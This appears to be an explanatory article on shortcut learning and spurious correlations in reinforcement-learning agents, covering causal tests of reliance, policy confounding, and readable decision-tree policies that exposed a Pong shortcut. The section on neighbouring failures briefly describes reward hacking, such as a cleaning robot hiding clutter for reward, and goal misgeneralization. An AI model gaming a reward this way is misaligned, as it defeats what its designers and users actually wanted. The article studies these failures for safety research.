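# Right actions for wrong reasons: spurious correlations in learned policies and how to detect them

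## When an agent does the right thing for the wrong reason

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations (the pixels of a video game, a robot's camera image, a user's request) and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The agent learns this rule in training rather than having it written by designers, and the learned rule can pick the correct action because of a feature that merely accompanied the correct answer in training. The agent's score looks perfect until that feature and the correct answer stop occurring together.

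The problem predates computers. A horse named Hans became famous for seeming to understand human language, until careful examination showed that he was responding to his questioners' faces. He could not answer when he could not see a face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the same effect in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling similar colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Among artificial agents, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in the video game Pong, and *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that call a tool because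 of a superficial cue in the prompt.

### Policies and the features they use

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly tries actions and learns a policy that collects as much of a numerical reward as possible (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). A household robot might gain reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and lose reward for breaking it. Other agents learn by copying demonstrations. Either way, the agent learns in a training environment, the range of situations that its designers chose or happened to have. Someone then measures its performance in a test environment, which may closely resemble the training environment or deliberately differ from it.

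An intended feature is a property of the situation that the task really turns on. A spurious feature, or proxy, goes with the right action in training but need not do so elsewhere. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up objects. The intended feature is the object's shape and pose; the spurious one is a background texture that always came with the object in the training data. A policy that depends on the texture in place of the object has learned a shortcut. The paper writes its ideal as an equation, with *u* for the intended feature, *v* for the spurious one and *a* for the action:

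P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

If someone already knows the object's shape and pose, also learning the background texture should not change their prediction of what the robot will do.

### Decisions and reasoning

An agent shows decision alignment when it chooses what its designer or user wanted, and reasoning alignment when that choice depends on the considerations they wanted it to depend on. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for AI advisors, in a study of which advisors people prefer. Its example is a parent who puts family first and asks whether to accept a promotion. The table compares this with a version of the picking robot example in which the cup always stood on the same tablecloth during training.

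| | Picking robot | Advisor to a parent who puts family first |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, right reasoning | Grasps the cup, guided by the cup's shape and position | Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children |
| Right decision, wrong reasoning | Grasps the cup, guided by the tablecloth | Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later |
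| Wrong decision, right reasoning | Tracks the cup's shape and position but closes the gripper too soon | Take the promotion, because the extra money is how you will care for them |
| Wrong decision, wrong reasoning | Reaches for the tablecloth after someone has moved the cup | Take the promotion, because success at work comes first |

A robot that follows the tablecloth goes from the right action to the wrong one when someone moves the cup, even though its policy has not changed. A good record is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, and a bad record can mislead too. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through electronic health records, scores an agent's investigation separately from its verdict because a sound investigation can still end in a wrong verdict through one local misreading. An agent can also reach the correct verdict after skipping a decisive check,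 so the benchmark reports a stricter accuracy measure that gives credit only when the verdict is correct and the investigation has no defects.

"Reasoning" means different things in the two example columns. For the robot it means the features its action depends on, while for the advisor it means the reasons the advisor states. An agent's stated reasons can be entirely unconnected to what its action depends on, as they were in the advisor study. The researchers fixed both the recommendation and the value that was to justify it, then generated text to fit, so a reader can't tell from the text what produced the recommendation.

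Much recent work on language models concerns stated reasons. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), an analysis of 10,734 reasoning traces from small language models, reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of correct answers. *R-Align* (2026) applies the term "spurious correctness" to language models that judge other models' answers, as when a judge reaches the right verdict because of a bulleted list. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the decision, and establishing this takes separate evidence. What follows is about the features an action depends on.

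### Measuring what an action depends on

The equation for the ideal robot fails as a test if the cup and the tablecloth never separate in the data. A policy that follows only the tablecloth then also satisfies the equation, because the cup's position determines the tablecloth's. More data of the same kind will not help distinguish the two policies.

The solution is to set a feature by hand, which statisticians write as do(F = f). The difference from merely observing F = f is clearest when two quantities share a cause. Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of the moon in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the tidal range is a decent predictor of how light the night will be. Altering the tide with a barrier would remove this link without making the night any brighter. The moon's phase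 is a confounder, a common cause that makes two features vary together though neither causes the other.

A policy's reliance on a feature is how much its action changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. Write *x* for the rest of the situation, and *f* and *f′* for two values of the feature. Reliance is then the difference

P(action = a | do(F = f), x) − P(action = a | do(F = f′), x)

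*DRCFS* (2023), a paper on identifying causal features from data, uses a similar definition of a direct causal effect, in which one variable directly affects an outcome if intervening on it can change the outcome while all other variables stay fixed. A policy can rely on a variable to different degrees in different situations. For example, it might use the tablecloth only when the cup is partly hidden. A single figure for a policy's reliance is therefore an average over situations that someone has to choose.

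### The grass-sand maze

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) built a small world to make such a measurement. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lies at the end of either the left or the right corridor, and the episode finishes when the agent reaches either end. The floor is grass or sand.

The researchers trained two agents. Agent A saw only two kinds of maze, in which the floor type always indicated the pill's location. Agent B saw all four combinations of floor type and pill location. The analyst then takes the role of an outsider who knows nothing about the training, sees both agents collect their pills, and must work out whether each agent goes to the pill or to the location the floor type indicates.

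The researchers picked one of the two paired mazes at random, then decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other side, and recorded which end the agent finished at. They did the same with the floor type. They used 1,000 runs for each estimate.

| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
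| left, when the pill is set to the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is set to the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the floor is set to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, when the floor is set to sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The paper's text pairs sand with left and grass with right in agent A's training. Its results fit only the reverse pairing, grass with left, which the rest of this account assumes.)

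The first two rows show no meaningful difference between the agents. A value of 0.996 could even mean that an agent made no mistakes, because the researchers' estimates start from a flat prior, under which 250 successes in 250 tries would give 0.996. When the pill's location is set by hand, agent A finds it about half the time, while agent B still almost always finds it.

Agent A's 0.536 comes from what statisticians call the adjustment formula. The floor and the pill vary together because of an unobserved confounder, whatever process paired them, so the formula takes each floor type separately and then weights the two by how common they are overall:

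P(left | do(pill left)) = P(left | grass, pill left) × P(grass) + P(left | sand, pill left) × P(sand)

Ordinary observation and the adjustment formula use the same two probabilities of going left but weight them differently. In the mazes that agent A normally meets, a pill on the left always comes with grass, so observation gives grass a weight of 1 and sand a weight of 0, and the result is 0.996. The adjustment formula gives sand a nonzero weight.

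Déletang and colleagues do not print the separate terms, but we can reconstruct them from their other figures if we assume that agent A ignores the pill. On grass it goes left with probability 0.996. On sand it goes right with probability 0.987, and so left with probability 0.013. If about 53 percent of the randomly drawn mazes had grass, the sum is 0.996 × 0.53 + 0.013 × 0.47, or 0.534, close to the reported 0.536. Although that value is near chance, agent A's choice is almost perfectly predictable from the floor. It finds the pill about half the time because the pill is on the side it associates with that floor about half the time.

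The formula requires the probability that agent A goes left on sand when the pill is on the left. That combination never occurs in the paired mazes, so no amount of watching the agent there could provide an estimate. The researchers could use the formula only because they had moved the pill.

Subtracting the table's values for a feature's two settings shows how much each agent relies on that feature. Setting the pill to the left instead of the right raises agent A's probability of going left by only 0.009, from 0.527 to 0.536, while setting the floor to grass instead of sand raises it by 0.983. For agent B, the differences are 0.992 for the pill and 0.012 for the floor. Agent B's middling values in the last two rows are therefore a good sign, since the pill was on the left in about half of those mazes whatever the floor.

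The result has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They give the number of runs but no confidence intervals, though the differences are so large that this hardly matters. More important, moving the pill shows that agent A does not go by the pill, but not what it goes by instead. In this maze the floor is an obvious candidate, but in a richer environment the analyst would first have to think of the right one. Agent B's result likewise shows only that it does not depend on the floor. If every training pill had been the same colour, this experiment could not reveal whether the agent depended on colour.

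### Neighbouring failures

Reward hacking begins with a flawed reward. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, the owners of a cleaning robot want everything put back where it belongs, but the reward counts only visible clutter, so the robot may learn to earn full reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. In the grass-sand maze, by contrast, the reward works as intended. An agent earns it by reaching the pill, and agent A misses it whenever the floor type does not match the pill's location. Real cases can be harder to classify. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, acknowledges that if the people who rated answers during training had an incentive to give high marks for helpfulness, a language model that helps where it should not has been following a flawed reward.

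Testing a model on new examples of the same kind as its training examples can reveal overfitting, because an overfitted model has learned accidents of the particular examples it saw. The same test misses a shortcut, which works on the new examples too. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned location instead of shape.

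*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on a shortcut. The model predicts how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another on a given problem. On ordinary test problems, it reached an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) of 0.85. When the researchers stretched the numerical values in the test problems in a way that doesn't change how either algorithm searches, the R² dropped to 0.23. A second model, limited to features that the stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 on both sets. Anyone who compared the two models only on the ordinary test would have picked the one with the shortcut.

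An agent that lacks skill fails in another way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish agents that do nothing sensible in a new environment from agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, and call the second failure goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert bot that already did so. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles but followed the new bot from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties.

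Following the partner was a shortcut that the agent carried out competently. Other policies that rely on a spurious feature may act incoherently once that feature disappears. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was capable of the intended task in the new environment.

### Whether a proxy that works is a wrong reason

Agent A's designer might object that the agent did nothing wrong. In every maze it trained on, the floor predicted the reward as well as the pill did. A policy that reliably finds the reward has solved the problem it was given, and calling its reason "wrong" only expresses a preference for a different solution.

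Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The others objected to a correlation because it would not carry over to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was not something a human would use (53), with some papers giving several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that what makes a correlation spurious "is rarely a property of the data itself". A non-causal proxy can also be useful. Someone who predicts the tide from the brightness of the night will do fairly well, because the moon affects both and its cycle is stable.

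Even if all of that is true, the designer's conclusion does not follow. "Wrong" here means wrong relative to the intended task and the situations the agent will meet, and we can state both. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* discusses a program that uses the background of a photograph to classify the bird in it as a landbird or a waterbird. The background is spurious if the user wants to know what kind of bird it is, but if the user wants the birds in the same photographs sorted by habitat, the background is what matters and the birds' own features become the proxy.

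The situations an agent faces matter just as much. Tanaka and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it adds information about the right answer during training but none during deployment. By that definition, agent A's floor rule is harmless as long as someone keeps laying the floors to match, and becomes a defect in the first maze where nobody does. A designer can't require a feature to work everywhere because, as Bell and Wang point out, every correlation breaks down under some conceivable distribution of data. A designer who wants an agent to generalize therefore has to specify which situations it should generalize to.

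The definitions differ on whether a proxy that never fails is spurious. Under Tanaka and colleagues' definition, it is not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts even a perfect correlation as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no unified formal definition. The difference matters less for a deployed agent, because its designers can seldom guarantee that a proxy will hold in every situation the agent meets. It still matters when the objection to a proxy is that using it is unfair, because a proxy can predict very well and still be something nobody should base the decision on.

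We can measure reliance without settling any of this. Agent A's reliance on the floor is 0.983 regardless of what its designers intended. To call that a fault, they also have to specify what the agent is for and which floors it will encounter.

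## Why reward alone does not teach a policy the right reasons

Agent A learned to follow the floor even though its reward worked as intended. The features a policy uses to choose an action affect its reward only if they change the action, so training can produce a policy that acts for the wrong reasons even when the reward is correct.

### Policies that earn the same reward

For a task with a single decision, a policy's average reward in training is

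J(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) R(x, a)

where P(x) is how often situation *x* comes up in training, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* there, and R(x, a) is the resulting reward. If a situation never comes up, P(x) is zero and the policy's behaviour there drops out of the sum. In the grass-sand maze, a policy that goes to the pill and a policy that goes by the floor differ only in the mismatched mazes. Agent A never met those in training, so J is the same for both policies. Such policies are observationally equivalent: nothing that happens in training distinguishes them. Longer tasks are no different, because two policies that agree in every situation they reach also go on to reach the same situations.

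The policy an agent learns depends on its network's design, starting values and update procedure. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* attributes shortcuts to availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature. A robot's policy may come to depend on the background texture because the network can extract it more easily than the object's shape and pose, even if shape and pose better predict the right action.

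*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* traces this order of learning in image classifiers. In one experiment, a network sorted handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), with the digit's colour available as a shortcut. The network learned to use colour quickly and relied on the digit itself only later. In the paper's mathematical model, this happens because a network first learns the features that account for most of the variation in its data. Adding random noise to the images increased the dependence on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the answer. Smaller batches (the groups of examples used to compute each update) reduced this dependence.

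So details of training that have nothing to do with the task can change which feature a network relies on. It is less clear how far this applies to agents, because the experiments used classifiers and the analysis assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features.

### When the proxy earns more

A tie is the mild case. Agents often read the intended feature imperfectly, and a proxy can then earn more than the real thing.

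Suppose a robot has to choose between left and right, and each is correct half the time. Its camera is a little blurry, so its reading of the intended feature points to the correct action 95 percent of the time. The proxy points to the correct action 99 percent of the time, and the two readings err independently. The table shows the expected counts in 10,000 situations, and what happens if the proxy is less reliable.

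| | Proxy right 99% of the time | Proxy right 90% of the time | Proxy uninformative (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to the correct action | 9,405 | 8,550 | 4,750 |
| Only the proxy does | 495 | 450 | 250 |
| Only the intended feature does | 95 | 950 | 4,750 |
| Neither does | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Successes if the policy follows the proxy | 9,900 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Successes if it follows the intended feature | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

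In the first column, following the proxy gets the most reward of any available policy, including those that combine both features. The two features disagree in 590 situations, and the proxy is right in 495 of them. A learner that maximises reward perfectly will therefore follow the proxy, and a better optimiser will not change that. If the proxy becomes uninformative, the learner's success rate drops to 50 percent, which is chance. A policy that follows the other feature gets less reward in training but still succeeds 95 percent of the time after the change.

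If the proxy is right only 90 percent of the time, following the intended feature earns more reward. The two features now disagree in 1,400 situations, and the intended feature is right in 950 of them. The advantage switches when the two are equally reliable, so a designer can either make the proxy less reliable or make the intended feature more reliable. For example, a sharper camera that raised the accuracy of the robot's reading to 99.5 percent would make the intended feature the better choice even against the 99 percent proxy.

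Another remedy is to add training situations where the proxy is uninformative. If these make up a share *p* of training and the robot can't recognise them, following the proxy succeeds with probability 0.99 − 0.49*p*. This probability falls below 0.95 once *p* exceeds about 8 percent.

Tanaka and colleagues met this trade-off in practice when predicting which optimisation algorithm would perform best. They also tried computing the model's features from the ranks of the numerical values, which stretching cannot change. For the same kind of algorithms as before, this model's R² was 0.66 on both the ordinary and the stretched problems, so it no longer depended on the shortcut. But on the ordinary problems, these features performed worst of the sets they compared. Adding stretched problems to the training data also improved predictions on stretched test problems, but lowered R² on the ordinary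 ones by up to 0.31.

### Formal definitions of a shortcut

The ideal policy in the picking example satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), where *u* is the intended feature and *v* is the proxy. Suppose the robot with the blurry camera faces situations in which *u* is left. A policy that follows the proxy goes left with probability 1 when *v* is left and 0 when *v* is right, the largest possible violation of the condition. A policy that follows its reading of the intended feature goes left with probability 0.95 in both cases, which satisfies the condition. Satisfying it lowers this robot's success rate in training by four percentage points, so a designer who wants such a policy has to ask for something besides reward.

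Tanaka and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature leaves the policy out. In symbols, with *y* for the right answer, it reads:

In training: P(y | u, v) ≠ P(y | u)

In deployment: P(y | u, v) = P(y | u)

Here *u* must stand for the information the model actually receives, which for the robot is its imperfect reading. In training, when the reading is left, left is correct with probability 0.95. If the proxy also points left, the probability rises to 0.9995, and if the proxy points right, it falls to 0.16. Once the proxy is uninformative, the probability stays at 0.95 whichever way the proxy points.

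The definition covers only proxies that improve on the intended feature, not those that do equally well. In the grass-sand maze, an agent that sees the pill perfectly gains nothing from also seeing the floor, even in training. The first line of the definition therefore fails, and the maze does not strictly qualify.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* compares a model's answers on pairs of inputs, which does distinguish between policies that earn the same reward. It uses two kinds of pair. In the maze, the first kind has the pill on the same side but different floors, and the second has the same floor but the pill on different sides. The score for each kind is how often the model's two answers match minus how often the two right answers match. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two scores. An agent that always follows the floor scores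 −1 on the first kind, because its answers never match although the right answers always do, and +1 on the second, which gives it the maximum bias of 1. An agent that always goes to the pill scores 0 on both kinds, so its bias is 0.

Someone still has to supply the mismatched mazes. The definition of "shortcut" is also very broad. The paper proves that if a fully correct feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut under this definition. That shortcut feature could be the model's own pattern of answers, so the measure is informative only about a feature that someone has named in advance.

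### Where the correlation comes from

Confounders are the most familiar source of proxies. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which a patient's socioeconomic status affects both their treatment and their outcome. If the records omit socioeconomic status, an agent that learns from them may overestimate or underestimate the treatment's effect.

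Selecting which data to keep can correlate two features that have no common cause. Suppose a warehouse robot should lift large parcels with two arms and small ones with one, and that parcel size is unrelated to the lighting. The engineers want difficult cases, so they keep a recording only if the parcel was large or the room was dim. This filter removes the small parcels in bright rooms, so every remaining bright recording shows a large parcel. If all four combinations were equally common, only half of the dim recordings do. A policy trained on these recordings could learn to use two arms whenever the room is bright. In a causal diagram, the recording's inclusion is a collider, which has arrows pointing to it from two causes, whereas a confounder is a common cause with arrows pointing to two effects.

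### Habits that create a proxy

An agent's own routine can also produce the correlation. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. It differs from the grass-sand maze, where the researchers created the correlation by pairing the floor with the pill.

In one of their environments, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal and must then walk to the right and enter the goal of the same colour. It gains 1 for the correct goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. It can always observe its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

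That stops being true once the agent settles into a routine. It learns to move up at the start when the signal is green and down when it is purple, then to take the shortest path along that side. Because the two paths don't overlap, an agent on the upper path can infer that the signal was green. A policy that remembers the signal and a policy that uses only the current location now act the same way everywhere the agent goes and earn the same reward.

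When the trained agent reaches the green goal by its usual path, the reward is always +1. If someone places it there by hand, the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues say that a policy confounds a set of variables when observing those variables leads to different predictions about rewards or later situations than intervening to set them. They prove that whenever an agent following a routine can manage with only some of the variables the full task requires, this confounding is the reason.

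To test for it, they trained agents in the ordinary maze and evaluated them in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice pushes the agent from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. It does not change which goal is correct, and the agent could have taken the same detours in the original maze.

The researchers compared two standard learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy, so it learns only from what the current policy does. DQN (deep Q-network) is off-policy. It stores past experiences in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them after the policy has changed.

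PPO's score on the ice at first rose with its training score, then fell as the agent settled on its two paths. DQN kept performing optimally in both mazes long after it had found the best policy, apparently because its buffer still held experiences from earlier, more varied behaviour. With a buffer of 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, DQN's score on the ice also fell.

An agent's actions separate its location from the signal only while they vary independently of the signal. Once the first move depends on the colour, every later location does too, so the agent no longer gathers the data that would expose its shortcut. This is surprising because an agent that tries actions and sees the results should be better placed than one that only studies records. Deng and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning agents can sometimes estimate the effects of their actions directly.

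The early rise in PPO's score suggests that the agent used the signal for a while and then stopped, which fits Suau and colleagues' suggestion that later training makes the network forget variables it no longer needs. A policy could therefore pass a test halfway through training and fail the same test at the end.

Random actions help in some cases. DQN handled the ice even with the small buffer if it kept taking random actions 10 percent of the time. PPO's performance no longer declined when the researchers replaced its chosen action with a random one 20 percent of the time. The same kind of randomness was not enough in Key2Door, where the agent collects a key near the start of a corridor and then opens a door at the far end. In training, the agent always starts at the key's end, so being near the door means having the key. When the researchers then started the PPO agent near the door without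 the key, it failed. Random steps during training probably seldom take the agent that far without passing the key.

The problem also occurs in tasks that don't need memory. In a third environment, Diversion, the agent can see its full position but learns to ignore its row because its usual path stays in the top row. All three environments are tiny grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often policy confounding matters in realistic settings, but they cite earlier reports of agents in more complex environments that used a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to decide what to do next. A human demonstrator's habits can create similar correlations for a policy that learns by copying.

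### What doing well under every shift implies

Every shortcut described so far breaks under some change to the environment. Conversely, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does well under a large enough set of changes.

A causal model here is a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, along with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. "Doing well" means low regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable under the same conditions. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it without reference to the other variables, for example by moving an object a fixed distance.

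If the agent has zero regret under all of these changes, its choices determine the causal model exactly, for everything that influences the reward. If its regret is small, they determine an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including those it cannot observe.
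- The agent's decision does not change the environment in a way that affects its reward. Classifying an image meets this assumption, but walking through a maze does not.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could do well without knowing anything.
- Whoever extracts the model already knows the reward function and the list of variables.
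- The environment does not depend on an exact coincidence. A variable that changes the spread of an outcome but leaves its average precisely the same could escape detection, for instance. Such cases are so special that the theorem still holds for "almost all" environments in the mathematical sense.

Richens and Everitt let the agent know which change has occurred. This makes the agent's task easier and the result stronger, because an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge.

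The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to keep its reward high through every disturbance, an agent has to know how the reward's direct causes affect the reward, how other factors affect those causes, and so on back through the causal chain.

The proof turns this into a procedure for inferring the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a tank is full with probability 0.8 when a valve is open and 0.3 when it is closed. The agent cannot see the tank. It earns 1 for draining a full tank or leaving an empty one alone, and 0 otherwise, so an optimal agent drains the tank whenever it is more likely full than empty.

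An analyst who doesn't know these probabilities can find them by changing the environment and watching the agent. With probability *q*, the analyst opens the valve and lets the tank behave as usual. Otherwise the analyst empties the tank by hand. The agent knows *q* but not which of the two happened. The tank is full with probability 0.8*q*, so the agent begins to drain it when *q* passes 0.625, and the analyst calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The analyst then repeats the method with the valve closed, filling the tank by hand in the remaining cases. The agent switches at about 0.714, which gives a probability of 0.3. Since the two probabilities differ, the valve must affect the tank.

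The general proof works backwards in this way from the variables that directly affect the reward. An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late, so the recovered model is only approximate. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to find low-regret policies under these changes.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem by dropping the assumption that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. It also applies the results to multi-step tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation.

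Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the many changes with many goals. Their agent lives in one unchanging environment that it can observe completely, and it has to achieve sequences of up to *n* goals. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

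√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. For an agent with no shortfall and a transition that happens half the time, sequences of up to 51 goals guarantee an estimate within 0.1. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing of the kind holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

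In these results, the agent receives a description of the change or the goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to infer their task from their own history, so any model of the world they have must be in their memory.

### What a few successful tests leave open

Agent A had almost no regret in either of the mazes it trained on, and its choices contained next to no information about how the pill affects the reward. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes low regret under every mixture of local interventions. The theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model will do badly under some change, but it doesn't identify that change, which may never have been tested. Richens and Everitt expect, but do not prove, that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. A handful of test environments may also cover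 very little of what a designer cares about.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt argue that reward across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent cannot learn one if the training data are compatible with several models. For instance, if two variables always vary together, either could cause the other, and no amount of data can determine which without further assumptions or interventions.

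Finally, an agent with a correct causal model can still use proxies. Richens and Everitt note that a variable with no direct effect on the reward can still matter to the best decision, because it carries information about a variable that directly affects the reward. With a perfect causal model, the robot in the earlier example would follow the 99 percent proxy in training and abandon it once it learned that the proxy had become uninformative. It would violate P(a | u, v) = P(a | u) in training and still adapt perfectly to the change.

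This works only if the robot finds out about the change. If it doesn't, a policy that follows the proxy falls 45 percentage points short of the best possible once the proxy becomes uninformative. A policy that ignores the proxy falls only four points short in training and matches the best possible afterwards, so it protects a robot that may not notice the change from the larger loss.

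## Policies whose rules can be read, and what they revealed about Pong

In the grass-sand maze, the floor was the only obvious feature besides the pill that the policy might have relied on, but a video game has far more features than anyone can test by hand. Readable rules narrow the search by showing which features the policy uses.

Delfosse and colleagues built such policies for Atari games and called them Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes the policy base each decision on named, human-readable quantities. One of these agents exposed a shortcut in Pong that nobody had reported, although researchers had been training agents on the game for years.

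### From pixels to a decision tree

A SCoBot chooses each action in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames of the game into a list of objects. For each one, the list gives a class (such as "ball" or "enemy"), the current and previous position, the size, the colour and the orientation.
2. A relation extractor computes further quantities from this list, such as the distance between two objects along one axis or the speed of an object. People write these functions in advance.
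3. An action selector picks an action using only the quantities from the first two steps.

In symbols, the policy is s → Ω → Γ → a, where *s* is the recent frames, Ω the objects, Γ the relations and *a* the action.

The action selector is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each test compares one quantity with a threshold. In the skiing game, for example, one SCoBot steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A tree given only the two positions would need many tests to approximate this single test. When the researchers removed relations such as this distance from the inputs, the tree agents did worse in six of nine games. Agents with a neural network as the selector did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute the distances from the positions.

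Trees are hard to train with the gradual updates that reinforcement learning uses. Delfosse and colleagues therefore first train a small neural network as the selector, then copy its behaviour into a tree, a process called distillation. They report that the resulting agents score at least as well as deep agents, neural networks that choose actions directly from the pixels.

### How VIPER copies a network

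The copying algorithm, VIPER, comes from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. The obvious method is to record the network's play and fit a tree to the recordings. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to situations that the network never got into and so never demonstrated. VIPER deals with this in a loop:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records every situation along with the network's action.
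2. VIPER draws a training sample from its records, favouring situations where a mistake would be costly, and fits a tree to the sample.
3. The new tree plays. For each situation it reaches, VIPER records the action that the network would have chosen there.
4. VIPER adds these records to the earlier ones and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

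An older algorithm, DAgger, already had the tree play and the network supply the corrections. VIPER adds the weighting in step 2. The weight of a situation *s* is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action *a* now and follows the network afterwards, and V(s) is the expected future reward if it follows the network now as well. Suppose the ball in Pong is moving away, and the expected reward is 0.90 if the paddle goes up and 0.88 if it goes down. If the network goes up, the weight is 0.02. When the ball is about to arrive, the two values might be 0.90 and −0.80, which gives a weight of 1.70. VIPER is then 85 times as likely to draw the second situation. For networks that learn only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities for Q.

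The weighting lets a small tree use its tests in states where the choice of action matters most. In Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes (tests and end points together) for a perfect score with VIPER, and 7,967 with unweighted DAgger. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees of a given size did about equally well with either method in their own Pong experiments. One explanation they offer is that their trees can compare two quantities in a single test.

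### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the other player misses. The agent plays against a computer-controlled opponent, and a match ends with a score between −21 and 21. The SCoBot averaged 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play.

Reading the tree reveals a problem that the score doesn't show. In the game situation Delfosse and colleagues illustrate, the tree chose its action by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

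This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, even while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The researchers let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6 percent, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 99.5 percent. The opponent lags slightly behind the ball, but the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an estimate that is a few pixels off can still be good enough.

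The ball also flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this made the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue, though they did not test this by removing the flicker. If they are right, Pong resembles the case of the robot with the blurry camera, where a policy using the proxy could earn more reward than one using the intended feature. But the SCoBot received its list of objects from the game's memory, not from the screen image, so it is unclear how much the flicker affected it.

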